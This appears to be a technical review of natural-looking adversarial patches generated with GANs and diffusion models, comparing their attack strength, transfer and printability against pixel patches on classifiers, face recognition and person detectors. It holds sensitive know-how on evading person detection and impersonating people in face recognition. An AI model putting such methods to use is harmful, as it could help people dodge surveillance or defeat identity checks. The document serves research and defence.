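The user study followed Hu and colleagues' procedure, but each of its two surveys had 250 participants instead of 24. In one, people saw three flower patches, three patches made with Brown and colleagues' method and three made with LaVAN, an earlier method that makes small patches of visible noise. The reported share of "natural" votes was 90.0% for the flower patches, 12.0% for Brown and colleagues' method and 0.4% for LaVAN. In the other survey, which mixed flower patches with real flower photographs, the share was 89.6% for the patches and 97.2% for the photographs.

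All five percentages equal a whole number of votes out of 250, which suggests that each describes one picture rather than an average of three. Even so, 224 people accepted a generated flower as natural and 243 accepted a real one. The gap between latent patches and photographs was much larger in Hu and colleagues' survey. A very short search and a generator trained on a single subject may both contribute to the difference. However, people judged the flowers in isolation, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that a flower can look out of place in some scenes.

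The physical trials used patches printed at 300 dots per inch and filmed with an iPhone 6S, indoors and outdoors, with varied positions, distances, lighting and camera angles. The classifier reportedly gave the target label in more than 90% of frames. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so thousands of frames may represent only a few different situations.

Doan and colleagues suggest that the patches survive printing because they come from a distribution of natural images and work on any input. The researchers did not correct for the printer's colours, which fits this explanation. Filming a pixel patch of the same size in the same scenes would test the explanation.

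### Giving up the flower appearance

When appearance doesn't matter, Doan and colleagues use the classifier's gradients to update the generator's weights instead of $z$, until random codes produce effective patches. These patches no longer look like flowers and are closer to pixel patches, but they can be much smaller.

They compared these patches with LaVAN's on Inception-V3, using 14 target labels and patches that cover 2% of the image. When the classifier had to give the target label with at least 90% confidence, the success rate was 72.9%, compared with 28.3% for LaVAN. Their claim of an improvement of up to 44 percentage points over earlier attacks comes from this result. The table's labels are unclear, but without the confidence requirement the rates appear to be 98.1% and 74.1%, a difference of 24 points.

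Pavlitskaya and colleagues summarise the comparison by saying that TnT's success rate is up to three times as high. That figure is for patches from the retrained generator, so it isn't evidence that natural-looking patches are stronger.

In tests on VGG-16 at several patch sizes, the flowers did about as well as Brown and colleagues' undisguised noise patches and clearly better than their disguised ones. However, the flowers were highly effective only when they covered more than about 10% of the image, while the retrained generator's patches reached nearly 100% success at about 5%. Natural-looking patches therefore had to be larger to work as well.

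Latent patches had a clearer advantage against two CIFAR-10 classifiers whose training had included pixel patches as a defence. All the patches in this test measured 11 × 11 pixels, about 12% of the image. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly:

| Patch | DOA defence | AT-FullLO defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| Flower patch | 13.8% | 11.0% |
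| LaVAN | 84.6% | 78.4% |
| Pixel patch from the defence's own code | 80.4% | 72.2% |

A pixel search could in principle have found these flowers, since they consist of pixels, but it didn't, and the defences were trained to resist only the patches that such searches usually find. Doan and colleagues suggest that adding flower patches to the training might protect against them, but that an attacker could then switch to another subject.

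### Searching BigGAN's internal layers

An attacker can also keep the generator's weights fixed and change its internal activations. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did this with BigGAN. Like Zhao and colleagues, they wanted errors that reveal something about the classifier, in this case which visible features mislead it.

They add a perturbation $\delta$ to the output of one of BigGAN's internal stages and let the remaining stages finish the picture. They found that small changes to the generator's input improved the results further. If $G_1$ stands for the stages before the perturbation and $G_2$ for those after it, the patch is

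$$P = G_2(G_1(z) + \delta)$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is an ordinary generated picture, so a search that includes $\delta$ can still produce every picture that a search over $z$ can. It can also produce others, because $G_1$ can produce only a small fraction of the signals that $G_2$ accepts. Suppose $z$ is a single number, $G_1(z) = (z, z)$ and $G_2(h_1, h_2) = (h_1, h_2, h_1 + h_2)$. A search over $z$ can produce only multiples of $(1, 1, 2)$. Changing $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately also gives $(1, 0, 1)$ and every other picture whose third pixel is the sum of the first two. A search over the pixels themselves can produce any three values.

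Perturbing a generator's deeper layers makes more images reachable, but an arbitrary perturbation can produce an incoherent image because the later layers were trained only on the activations that earlier layers normally produce. Limiting $z$ doesn't prevent this, which is one reason to judge the finished image instead.

Casper and colleagues tried three ways of inserting the result. The first generates a square patch and pastes it into a photograph. The second replaces part of the generator's internal signals for a scene, which changes one region of the image. The third cuts out the pixels that changed most in such a region and uses them as an irregularly shaped patch. Square patches generally worked best.

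### Disguising the target class

The search minimises the classifier's cross-entropy loss for the target class, averaged over photographs, positions and random distortions, plus a penalty on the patch's appearance:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1\,TV(P) + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{logistic}}[D(P)] + \lambda_3\,H[C'(P)] - \lambda_4\,L_{\text{CE}}[C'(P),\, y_{\text{target}}]$$

The total variation term $TV$ favours smooth patches. The term with $\lambda_2$ penalises patches that BigGAN's discriminator $D$ classifies as fake, which makes the patch look more real. Most latent searches don't use the discriminator.

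The other two terms use a separate classifier $C'$. $H$ is the entropy of its prediction, which measures uncertainty and ranges from zero, if one class has a probability of 100%, to about 6.9, if all 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally likely. Lowering it makes the patch look like some definite class. The easiest class to resemble might be the target, so the final term favors a patch that $C'$ does not assign to the target. In Casper and colleagues' method, the search determines which class the patch resembles, whereas Lapid and colleagues' classifier term requires a class chosen in advance.

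For $C'$, they used classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, because their features were easier to interpret. The disguise can still fail. One patch meant to be classified as a pufferfish showed a crane, and the classifier also classified it as a crane at full size. But its colours and pattern also resembled a pufferfish, and shrinking the patch for the attack may have hidden the crane's details.

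### The comparison of 250 disguised patches

Casper and colleagues compared the complete method with six reduced versions, which left out the generator, some or all of the disguise terms, or both. The version with neither the generator nor any disguise terms is the pixel method of Brown and colleagues. All the patches covered one sixteenth of the picture, started from a generated image and targeted randomly chosen classes of ResNet50.

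For each version, they continued until they had 250 disguised patches. A patch counted as disguised if ResNet50 did not classify the patch by itself as the target class. They then pasted each patch into 100 images and averaged the classifier's confidence in the target class.

The pixel patches were the least effective of the seven groups and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. Ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of the patch, gave an average confidence of only 0.0024, which shows that a small picture of the target is not enough to mislead ResNet50. The flower experiments, which used larger patches, lacked this control.

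Casper and colleagues made 100 more patches with the complete method and selected the ten that worked best digitally. They printed these and photographed each next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The average confidence in the target class over the 90 photographs was 0.312, which was less than half below the digital results. The standard deviation was 0.318, so some combinations worked well and others hardly at all. They didn't report the same test for pixel patches, so this experiment can't show whether a generator helps a patch stay effective when printed.

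They also checked whether the visible content of the patches causes the errors. Patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. Pasting a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee changed the prediction from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested more systematically whether patches can reveal what triggers a classifier's errors. They trained 12 hidden associations into a classifier, such as labelling images with a fork as "cicada", and compared seven existing methods for revealing the triggers to people. The feature-level patches did best overall in this comparison, which also included pixel patches.

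### Face patches and transfer

An image prior may also help when the attacker doesn't have the target model. Xiao, Gao and colleagues studied this in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), using patches shaped like an eyeglass frame or a respirator. A face recognition system converts each photograph $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$ and decides that two photographs show the same person if the distance between their features is small enough. The attacker can impersonate someone by reducing the distance to that person's photograph, or avoid recognition by increasing the distance to their own.

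Their pixel patches showed signs of overfitting to the model used for the search. As the permitted change to each pixel grew, success on other models rose and then fell. Patches also transferred much better when the search began with the target person's face rather than the attacker's, so the pixel search was missing better solutions.

Xiao and colleagues then filled the same region with part of a face from StyleGAN2 and searched the generator's latent space. The table shows the impersonation success rates for an eyeglass frame optimised on the ArcFace system. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services.

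| Patch | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own face, pasted in | 47.3% | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 9.0% |
| Pixel patch, starting from the attacker | 100% | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Pixel patch, starting from the target | 100% | 49.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 7.5% |
| Latent patch | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 17.0% |

All three optimised patches fooled ArcFace every time, so the advantage of the latent patch appears only in transfer to other systems. The improvement was larger for avoiding recognition, where the success rate against Face++ rose from 16.3% to 79.8%. However, when Xiao and colleagues optimised impersonation patches on FaceNet, pixel patches that started from the target transferred better than latent patches to three of the four other systems on the same set of photographs.

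How well the patches transferred between face recognition models depended heavily on the generator's training images. A StyleGAN2 trained on cars gave patches that fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time but CosFace only 9.5%, so looking natural isn't enough to make a patch transfer well. Xiao and colleagues conclude that face-like features help because different face recognition systems respond to them in similar ways.

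The choice of latent space also had a large effect on the success rate, even on ArcFace itself. Searching over $z$ succeeded in 41.8% of cases, and searching over the vector $w$ that StyleGAN2 computes from $z$ succeeded in 95.8%. Giving each layer its own copy of $w$ to adjust raised this to 100%. These figures favor searching deeper layers, but each search had only 100 updates with a learning rate of 0.01. A coordinate of $z$ could move only about 1 unit in that time, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

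In a small physical test, one volunteer wore printed eyeglass frames for three target identities. On two systems not used in the search, the latent patches brought his features closer to the target's than pixel patches did in five of six comparisons, though one of those five differences was only about one point on a 100-point scale. The test measured similarity, not how often impersonation succeeded.

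### Why classifier and detector results differ

Latent patches are usually weaker than pixel patches against person detectors, and Xiao and colleagues found a similar loss on ImageNet classifiers. They optimised a separate patch for each of 1,000 images, either in pixels or over BigGAN's $z$ with the class label set to the target. The table gives the success rates on ResNet101, which they used for the search, and on ResNet50, which they didn't:

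| Patch width in pixels | Pixel patch, ResNet101 | Latent patch, ResNet101 | Pixel patch, ResNet50 | Latent patch, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50.1% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 89.9% | 11.0% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 80 | 99.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 52.4% | 0.2% | 12.9% |
| 120 | 100% | 73.5% | 0.7% | 25.1% |

The 1.1% is probably a misprint, because it is lower than both the rate for a smaller patch and the same patches' rate on ResNet50. In the other results, the pixel patches are much stronger on the known model and almost useless on the other model, while latent patches of 60 pixels or more keep part of their effect there.

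The table also shows that attacking a classifier isn't enough to remove the loss. The task may still matter, because a patch that merely stands out can mislead a classifier but should do little against a detector, as Brown and colleagues argued. To hide a person, a patch has to suppress every confident box around that person, including boxes that depend on a face or legs the patch doesn't cover.

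The size of the search space is another likely reason. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet patches and Hu and colleagues' detector patches came from searches over $z$ alone. Casper and colleagues also changed the generator's internal signals, which lets the search reach more images, while the later stages still tend to produce coherent shapes and textures.

Their selection rule also affects the result, because it discards patches that resemble their target. A strong pixel patch can succeed through that resemblance, as Brown and colleagues' toaster patch did. Suppose half of a method's patches resemble the target and reach a confidence of 0.8, while the other half don't and reach 0.3. The average is 0.55 over all patches but 0.3 over those the rule keeps. The rule can't fully explain the pixel patches' weaker result, however, because two of the other versions had even lower rates of disguise and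 still attacked more effectively.

The settings may also have favoured the generator. Casper and colleagues kept everything else identical across the seven versions, but a pixel search may need a different learning rate or more updates than a search inside BigGAN. In Doan and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, noise patches were about as effective as flower patches. Tuning each method separately and reporting all its patches, disguised or not, would show how much of the pixel patches' weakness comes from how Casper and colleagues ran the comparison.

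## How much attack strength is lost compared with pixel patches

How much attack strength a natural-looking patch loses against person detectors is easiest to measure in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues. They pasted latent and pixel patches onto the same INRIA test photographs and ran six detectors on them. The pixel patch, by Thys and colleagues, was made for YOLOv2, so the best latent patch to compare it with is the BigGAN dog made for the same detector. The table gives the AP in percent, which is 100% by construction when there is no patch.

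| Detector | Pixel patch | Latent patch | Difference | Plain grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 9.93 | 72.66 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51 | 43.50 | 20.99 | 74.17 |
| YOLOv3tiny | 8.74 | 32.12 | 23.38 | 67.52 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89 | 50.56 | 37.67 | 66.52 |
| YOLOv4tiny | 3.25 | 24.89 | 21.64 | 64.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 52.54 | 13.13 | 61.54 |

Natural-looking patches from a GAN's latent space are about 10 points weaker than pixel patches on YOLOv2, the detector used in both searches, and 13 to 38 points weaker on the five detectors that neither search used. In face recognition, however, Xiao and colleagues found that latent patches mostly transferred better than pixel patches.

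An attacker who can use the target detector's gradients does better with a latent patch made for that detector. But the pixel patch made for YOLOv2 is still stronger on all five other detectors. The difference in AP ranges from 1.3 points on YOLOv3tiny to 12.4 on YOLOv3, where the latent patch leaves an AP of 34.93% and the pixel patch leaves 22.51%.

Thys and colleagues also applied random distortions while optimising the pixel patch, which may have helped it transfer. Hu and colleagues made the latent patches in this comparison without such distortions. A cleaner comparison would run a pixel search and a latent search with the same photographs, loss and distortions on each of the six detectors.

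The loss in attack strength also depends on whether the attacker has gradients. When Lapid and colleagues searched without them, their latent patches were stronger than the pixel patches from competing black-box methods.

### Subtracting the effect of covering

The plain grey patch shows how much of each drop in AP comes from just covering the person. On YOLOv4, the grey patch lowers the AP from 100% to 66.52%. Compared with the grey patch, the latent patch made for YOLOv2 lowers the AP by 16 more points and the pixel patch lowers it by 54 more, so the latent patch achieves only 30% of the pixel patch's effect beyond covering. This share is 86% on YOLOv2, 41% on Faster R-CNN and between 59% and 65% on the other three detectors.

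Some transferred latent patches have almost no effect beyond covering. Hu and colleagues made one patch for each of the six detectors and tested it on the other five, which gives 30 transfers. In four of them, the AP is within about 2 points of the grey patch's or slightly above it:

| Latent patch made for | Tested on | AP | AP with grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | 61.78 | 61.54 |
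| YOLOv4tiny | Faster R-CNN | 59.97 | 61.54 |
| YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN | 59.42 | 61.54 |
| YOLOv3tiny | YOLOv4 | 65.13 | 66.52 |

A plain grey square is a fairer control than random noise, since an attacker could wear one without optimising anything. Compared with random noise, which leaves an AP of 73.00% on Faster R-CNN, all of these patches would seem to work. On YOLOv4tiny, white is an even stricter control than grey, with an AP of 59.66%.

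None of these controls looks like an ordinary printed shirt. *Diffusion to Confusion* adds an unoptimised, natural-looking picture as a control. With this picture, AP on YOLOv4 is 63.55%, slightly lower than the 65.13% with the latent patch made for YOLOv3tiny. On Faster R-CNN, AP with the picture is 67.01%, and the three weak patches lower AP by 5 to 8 points more than the picture does.

*Diffusion to Confusion* also tests the patches on three more detectors. Across all nine detectors, the average AP is 66.21% for the unoptimised picture, 36.99% for the latent patch made for YOLOv4tiny and 19.86% for the pixel patch. Relative to the unoptimised picture, the latent patch therefore lowers AP by about 63% as much as the pixel patch does.

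Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a much larger gap in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, where they made patches with 13 published methods to test defences. Without any defence, the person AP was 33.89% with pixel patches made by Thys and colleagues' method and 73.48% with BigGAN patches made by Hu and colleagues' method. There was no control patch in the comparison, so it's unclear whether the BigGAN patches did more than cover people.

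### UPC and the ensemble patch

Another way to make a patch look natural is to start with an ordinary picture and limit how far each pixel may change. Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC), an earlier method of this kind, is the other baseline in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Its patch, made for Faster R-CNN, reduces AP to between 48.62% and 64.21% on the six detectors. The latent patch made for Faster R-CNN reduces AP by a further 13 to 29 points on each detector.

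This shows that latent patches can beat another natural-looking patch, but UPC may be a weak baseline here. Even on Faster R-CNN, the detector it was made for, it leaves an AP of 61.87%, marginally higher than with the grey patch. It was probably tested under conditions unlike those it was optimized for.

Hu and colleagues also made an ensemble patch by optimising one dog image against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4tiny together. It transfers poorly to detectors that were not used in the search, with an AP of 51.71% on YOLOv4 and 61.28% on Faster R-CNN, practically the same as for a grey patch. It is also weak on YOLOv2, which was used in the search, with an AP of 49.42%.

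The patch made for YOLOv4tiny alone is stronger than the ensemble patch on five of the six detectors, so the ensemble search did not find the best available patch. On the three detectors used in that search, the ensemble patch lowers average AP to 34.5%, while the patch made for YOLOv3tiny, which was optimised without any of those three, lowers it to 26.3%.

An ensemble worked better in *Diffusion to Confusion*, which used Stable Diffusion to search for a patch against all nine detectors. This patch lowered the average AP to 32.35%, further than any patch the same method made for a single detector. The pixel patch was still much stronger, lowering the average AP to 19.86% even though its search used only one detector.

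### Testing on other photographs

A patch could also depend too much on the photographs used in the search. To check this, Hu and colleagues took 1,646 pictures of people running, walking and dancing from the MPII Human Pose dataset and set 329 of them aside for testing. They made all the patches for YOLOv4tiny. The AP in percent was:

| Photographs used in the search | INRIA test | MPII test | Both |
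|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 8.67 | 0.51 | 2.69 |
| MPII | 22.05 | 7.92 | 14.12 |
| Both | 18.45 | 6.32 | 11.68 |

The patch made with INRIA photographs transfers well, and even does better on MPII than the patch made with MPII photographs. Hu and colleagues suspect that combining the datasets didn't help because the photographs in them are too different. They also used different starting codes, which could account for part of the difference between the rows.

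INRIA photographs may be better for the search. Luck with the starting code is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Diffusion to Confusion* found the same ranking with another generator. On the MPII test, its patches left an AP of 2.38% when made with INRIA photographs, 4.04% with both sets and 6.10% with MPII photographs.

All three patches do better on MPII than on INRIA, so the people in the MPII photographs may be easier to hide. Hu and colleagues report no MPII results for a grey patch or a pixel patch. The experiment therefore shows that a latent patch can work on unfamiliar photographs, but not how much weaker it is than a pixel patch.

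### The cost for other pictures

The figures so far are for patches that look like dogs, and these patches are probably stronger than those a single search would usually find. Hu and colleagues obtained a mean AP of 14.95% from three starting codes, while the YOLOv4tiny patch in the main experiment leaves 8.67%. They note that they optimised the patches in that experiment further. If both figures refer to YOLOv4tiny, their default detector, a typical search would leave AP about 12 points higher than the pixel patch does, compared with 5 points higher in the main experiment.

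They also tried three other BigGAN classes: a bulbul (a songbird), a penguin and a peacock. They made each patch for a different detector and tested all three patches on all three detectors. The printed table is easy to misread because its columns give the detector used in the search, while the main table gives it in the rows. Here the AP for a dog made for the same detector is in brackets:

| Tested on | Bulbul, made for YOLOv2 | Penguin, made for YOLOv3tiny | Peacock, made for YOLOv4tiny |
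|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 23.40 (12.06) | 38.42 (31.61) | 44.47 (34.68) |
| YOLOv3tiny | 22.18 (32.12) | 12.57 (10.02) | 30.79 (21.69) |
| YOLOv4tiny | 24.36 (24.89) | 19.10 (18.61) | 25.16 (8.67) |

The dog patch is always stronger on the detector used in the search. The penguin is only 2.6 points behind, which could be due to the starting latent code, but the peacock's 16.5-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. The bulbul is much weaker than the dog on YOLOv2 but 10 points stronger on YOLOv3tiny, so the patch that works best on the detector used in the search may not transfer best to others.

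The experiment can't rank the classes by how much attack strength they lose, because it has only one patch per class and each patch targets a different detector. But an attacker who wants a particular animal should expect a different loss than was measured for dogs.

StyleGAN2 patches lost much more attack strength than BigGAN patches. Three anime faces made for YOLOv4tiny left APs of 34.34%, 36.10% and 40.24%, while the BigGAN dog left 8.67%. Compared with the grey patch, the faces lowered the AP by 25 to 30 points and the dog lowered it by 56. StyleGAN2 has the longer latent code, so a longer code does not ensure a stronger patch. The kind of image the generator can produce seems to matter more. A face may also be a poor choice for this attack because it could raise the detector's confidence that a person is present, though nobody has tested this explanation.

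The subject of the picture affects attack strength even without a generator. *DAP* optimises pixels directly and adds a penalty for differing from a chosen picture. On YOLOv3tiny, its patches leave the detector with an AP of 6.54% when the chosen picture is a dog, 18.43% for a bicycle and 42.67% for a cat. On YOLOv3, the figures are 32.63%, 45.46% and 38.87% in the same order, so the cat patch is weaker than the bicycle patch on YOLOv3tiny but stronger on YOLOv3.

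### A patch in a fixed place

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also compared latent and pixel patches, using a fixed patch to hide everything around it from YOLOv3. They optimised universal patches on COCO images that contain people, cars or bicycles, and tested them on 45 other images. Without a patch, the detector's AP for people was 80.3%. The last column shows each other patch's effect beyond that of a black square, as a share of the pixel patch's.

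| Patch | Person AP | Share of pixel patch's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black square | 55.2 | 0% |
| Pixel patch | 28.4 | 100% |
| BigGAN with random pixel changes, first patch | 39.3 | 59% |
| BigGAN with random pixel changes, second patch | 32.0 | 87% |
| BigGAN with latent shift | 41.8 | 50% |
| DCGAN with random pixel changes | 41.2 | 52% |
| BigGAN daisy made with Hu and colleagues' code | 40.4 | 55% |
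| DCGAN trained together with the patch | 46.0 | 34% |

The patches from frozen generators reduce AP to between 32.0% and 41.8%. They clearly lower it more than a black square does, but less than the pixel patch. The two BigGAN patches with random pixel changes differ by 7.3 points even though the paper describes them identically, so the small differences between the other frozen-generator patches mean little, especially with only 45 test images.

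Two of the comparisons are uneven. The DCGAN patch measures 64 × 64 pixels, while the BigGAN patches measure 128 × 128, four times the area, so the DCGAN patch is more effective for its size than its AP suggests. The patch made with Hu and colleagues' code was found by pasting it onto people's clothing in INRIA photographs, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the others.

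Experiments on a single photograph also show a loss of attack strength. A pixel patch measuring 80 × 80 pixels removed every detection after 5,000 epochs with a high learning rate. With a BigGAN patch of about 2.6 times the area, at least one car was still detected after 7,000 epochs. A smaller pixel patch, at 60 × 60 pixels, also left one detection after 100,000 epochs.

Most of these differences are small in the paper's overall mAP, which averages over several classes. The mAP is 43.8% without a patch and 4.2% with the black square, so optimising the patch can lower it by at most another 4.2 points. The pixel patch lowers it to 3.4%, and the generated patches lower it to between 3.8% and 4.4%. One BigGAN patch is therefore a weaker attack than the black square by mAP, although it lowers the person AP by 16 points more.

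Even the large first drop is hard to interpret. The black square lowers the person AP by less than a third but the mAP by 90%, so most of the mAP drop must come from other classes. Some of these probably have only a few objects in the 45 images, so a few missed objects can change their AP dramatically. Without a patch, the AP is already low for bicycles (2.2%) and cars (7.9%). Averaging these two with the person AP gives 30.1%, so the reported mAP must include other classes, which the paper doesn't list.

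Relying on mAP also affects the conclusions. Pavlitskaya and colleagues state that DCGAN and joint training attacked better than the frozen BigGAN. That holds for mAP when BigGAN is combined with random pixel changes, but the order is reversed for person AP. They also write that the pixel patches could suppress every box in the test images, which is inconsistent with a person AP of 28.4%.

### Detectors with a defence

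The loss in attack strength can disappear if the detector has a defence that recognises pixel patches. *Diffusion to Confusion* tests Segment and Complete (SAC), a network that finds patches and masks them before the image reaches the detector. On YOLOv2, SAC raises the AP under the pixel patch from 2.68% to 24.53%, but under the latent patch only from 12.06% to 16.32%. With SAC in place, AP is therefore about 8 points lower under the latent patch than under the pixel patch. The paper suggests that SAC misses natural-looking patches because it was trained on noisy ones.

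Zheng and colleagues also found that the SAC defence hardly affected BigGAN patches, under which AP stayed at about 73.5%. SAC weakened the pixel patches, raising AP from 33.89% to 52.37%, but they still reduced AP more than the BigGAN patches did.

### Why latent patches are weaker

The first of two common explanations for the lost strength is that the strongest patches lie outside the generator's range. The detector may be sensitive to a change that no latent code can produce, as in the example with three pixels. Hu and colleagues suspect such a limit when they try to make patches that withstand many distortions, and *DAP* gives the same reason for optimising pixels instead.

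Hu and colleagues argue for the second explanation, that detectors have learned to ignore natural variation. If so, any natural-looking patch would be weak, whichever method produces it.

Hu and colleagues' own results point to a third cause: the search often misses the best picture that the generator can produce. On YOLOv3, the latent patch made for YOLOv3 leaves an AP of 34.93%, but the one made for YOLOv3tiny leaves only 28.81%. The cost can be split into two parts. Let $a_{\text{latent}}$ be the AP with the latent patch that the search found, $a_{\text{pixel}}$ the AP with the pixel patch, and $a_{\text{best}}$ the lowest AP that any picture from the generator could achieve. Then

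$$a_{\text{latent}} - a_{\text{pixel}} = (a_{\text{latent}} - a_{\text{best}}) + (a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{pixel}})$$

The first part of the loss comes from the search falling short, and the second would remain even with a perfect search. On YOLOv3, the total loss is 12.4 points. Since $a_{\text{best}}$ can't be higher than 28.81%, the search accounts for at least 6.1 points, or about half. This assumes that both searches used the same class and norm threshold. The calculation gives no useful bound for the other five detectors, because the strongest latent patch on each is the one made for it. However, the ensemble patch was weaker than several others on the three detectors it was made for, which also suggests a search problem.

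#### Evidence on the generator's range

If range is the main limit, a generator that can draw more kinds of pictures should give stronger patches. Stable Diffusion is such a generator. This table compares patches made for each detector with the pixel patch made for YOLOv2:

| Detector | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion | Pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 11.62 | 2.13 |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 28.53 | 22.51 |
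| YOLOv3tiny | 10.02 | 8.31 | 8.74 |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 14.47 | 12.89 |
| YOLOv4tiny | 8.67 | 8.45 | 3.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | 37.81 | 39.41 |

Stable Diffusion gives a lower AP than the GAN on all six detectors, by 0.2 to 8.2 points. On YOLOv2, which the pixel patch was optimized to attack, nearly the whole gap to the pixel patch remains. Stable Diffusion's search procedure also differs from the GAN's in that it repeatedly adds noise to the patch and removes it, so the gains can't be attributed to its wider range of images alone.

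The generator's inability to draw fine, high-contrast detail is unlikely to be the main reason GAN patches are weaker than pixel patches. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies in both kinds of patch and found little difference in the high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail. However, two patches with the same amount of fine detail can still have it arranged very differently.

#### Evidence on naturalness

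The Stable Diffusion patches also count against the claim that strength must fall as naturalness rises. In a survey of 114 people, an average of 80.8% preferred them to Hu and colleagues' patches for the same detectors, so they were more natural as well as stronger. A trade-off may still exist among the best possible patches, but the BigGAN patches were evidently not among them.

Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) claim in *BadPatch* that their natural-looking patches match or beat the best patches that don't look natural. They start from a picture chosen by the attacker, convert it into a half-noised Stable Diffusion latent, and let each number in the latent change by at most 0.5. They also average the loss over the boxes that overlap labelled people, rather than using only the highest-scoring box, because they think relying on one box contributes to slow, unstable searches. If their claim holds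 up, a better search can recover much of the lost attack strength while keeping the patches natural-looking.

Removing the restriction on appearance doesn't always strengthen the attack. Normally, a text description guides Stable Diffusion throughout the search. When *Diffusion to Confusion* dropped the description after the first picture, the patch lost its natural look, but its AP on YOLOv4tiny was 8.21%, between the 8.45% for a dog and the 7.75% for a car when the description was kept.

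When *DAP* removed the penalty for differing from the chosen picture, the attack became stronger, with AP on YOLOv3tiny falling from 6.54% to 2.54%, but the patch turned into conspicuous noise. A generator's limited range can't explain this difference, because both searches could reach any arrangement of pixels. The result fits Hu and colleagues' argument, but the penalty requires the patch to resemble one particular picture, which is more restrictive than requiring it to look natural. The large difference between *DAP*'s dog and cat patches suggests that the choice of picture accounts for much of the lost attack strength.

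In *Diffusion to Confusion*, an ordinary, unoptimised picture leaves a lower AP than random noise on eight of nine detectors. The opposite would be expected if natural pictures affected detectors less than unnatural ones. Compared with a grey patch, however, the ordinary picture makes little difference on average, so detectors do seem largely unaffected by a typical picture. This doesn't show that they are also unaffected by the rare pictures that an optimiser would select.

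#### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Changing the norm threshold can't show whether range or naturalness accounts for the lost attack strength, because it affects both. When *DAP* ran Hu and colleagues' method on YOLOv3tiny, raising the threshold from 1 to 100 lowered the AP from 23.43% to 13.21% but also made the patches look less natural, as both explanations predict.

The search's share of the loss is the easiest to measure. An experimenter could run the BigGAN search from a hundred starting codes, with several learning rates and losses, and plot the lowest AP against the number of runs. If the curve kept falling towards the AP of a pixel patch made under the same conditions, the search would be the main problem. If it levelled off well above that AP, the cause would have to be the limited range of images the generator can produce or the weak effect of natural pictures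 on the detector.

The experimenter could then test the range by widening it while holding naturalness constant. For example, the search could change BigGAN's internal signals as well as $z$, as Casper and colleagues did for classifiers, with comparisons limited to patches that people rate as equally natural. A lower AP at the same rating would mean that the narrower range had excluded stronger natural-looking patches. Hu and colleagues' argument would be supported if the AP fell only when the ratings fell too.

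An experimenter could also test their argument by retraining a detector on photographs in which people wear random, unoptimised BigGAN pictures, then making new latent and pixel patches for it. If detectors learn to ignore the natural variation they encounter, the new latent patches should be weaker than before, while the pixel patches should lose less strength. If the generator's range is the only limit on latent patches, the gap in strength between the two types should stay about the same.

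## What happens when the patches are printed and worn

A digital test pastes the patch into a photograph exactly as the generator produced it. On a T-shirt, the same picture reaches the detector only after a printer, the cloth, the light and a camera have changed it. A simple model of these changes is

$$P_{\text{seen}} = R\big(a\,W(c(P)) + b\big) + n$$

Here $c$ is the printer's colour conversion, and $W$ is the distortion from folds and perspective. Lighting and camera exposure determine the contrast $a$ and the brightness $b$. $R$ is the downscaling to the detector's input size, and $n$ is camera noise.

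### From the printer to the detector

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen shows, so very saturated colours come out duller. Thys and colleagues penalised unprintable colours for this reason, but Hu and colleagues did not. The omission probably matters little for a latent patch, because pictures of dogs contain few extreme colours. Leaving out the penalty doesn't seem to make a patch stronger either. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) compared one pixel patch made with the penalty to one made without it. In a digital test on YOLOv2, the AP was 24.97% with the penalty and 44.60% without, where a lower AP means a stronger patch.

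Cloth bends the printed patch and puts parts of it in shadow, and an arm or a bag may cover some of it. A flat patch also looks narrower when it turns sideways. At an angle $\theta$, it appears $\cos\theta$ times its full width, which is 71% at 45 degrees and half at 60.

The patch covers fewer pixels as the wearer moves away from the camera. If the camera has a horizontal field of view of 65 degrees and the detector's input is 416 pixels wide, a print 30 cm wide covers about 49 pixels at 2 metres, 20 at 5 metres and 11 at 9 metres. A BigGAN patch is 128 pixels wide, so at 9 metres each input pixel averages a block of about 12 by 12 patch pixels.

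Bagley and colleagues use the term "colour mixing" for this averaging. Fine stripes with brightness values of 0.2 and 0.8 blend into a uniform 0.5, while a large dark area stays dark. The patch loses any effect that depends on the fine detail. Using a generator doesn't automatically avoid this problem, since Zheng and colleagues found about as much fine detail in BigGAN patches as in pixel patches.

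### The T-shirt trial

Hu and colleagues printed a dog patch on a T-shirt at 40 × 30 cm. This patch, made for YOLOv4tiny, reduces the detector's AP to 8.67% in the digital test. They had optimised it without simulating distortions such as folds or changes of angle.

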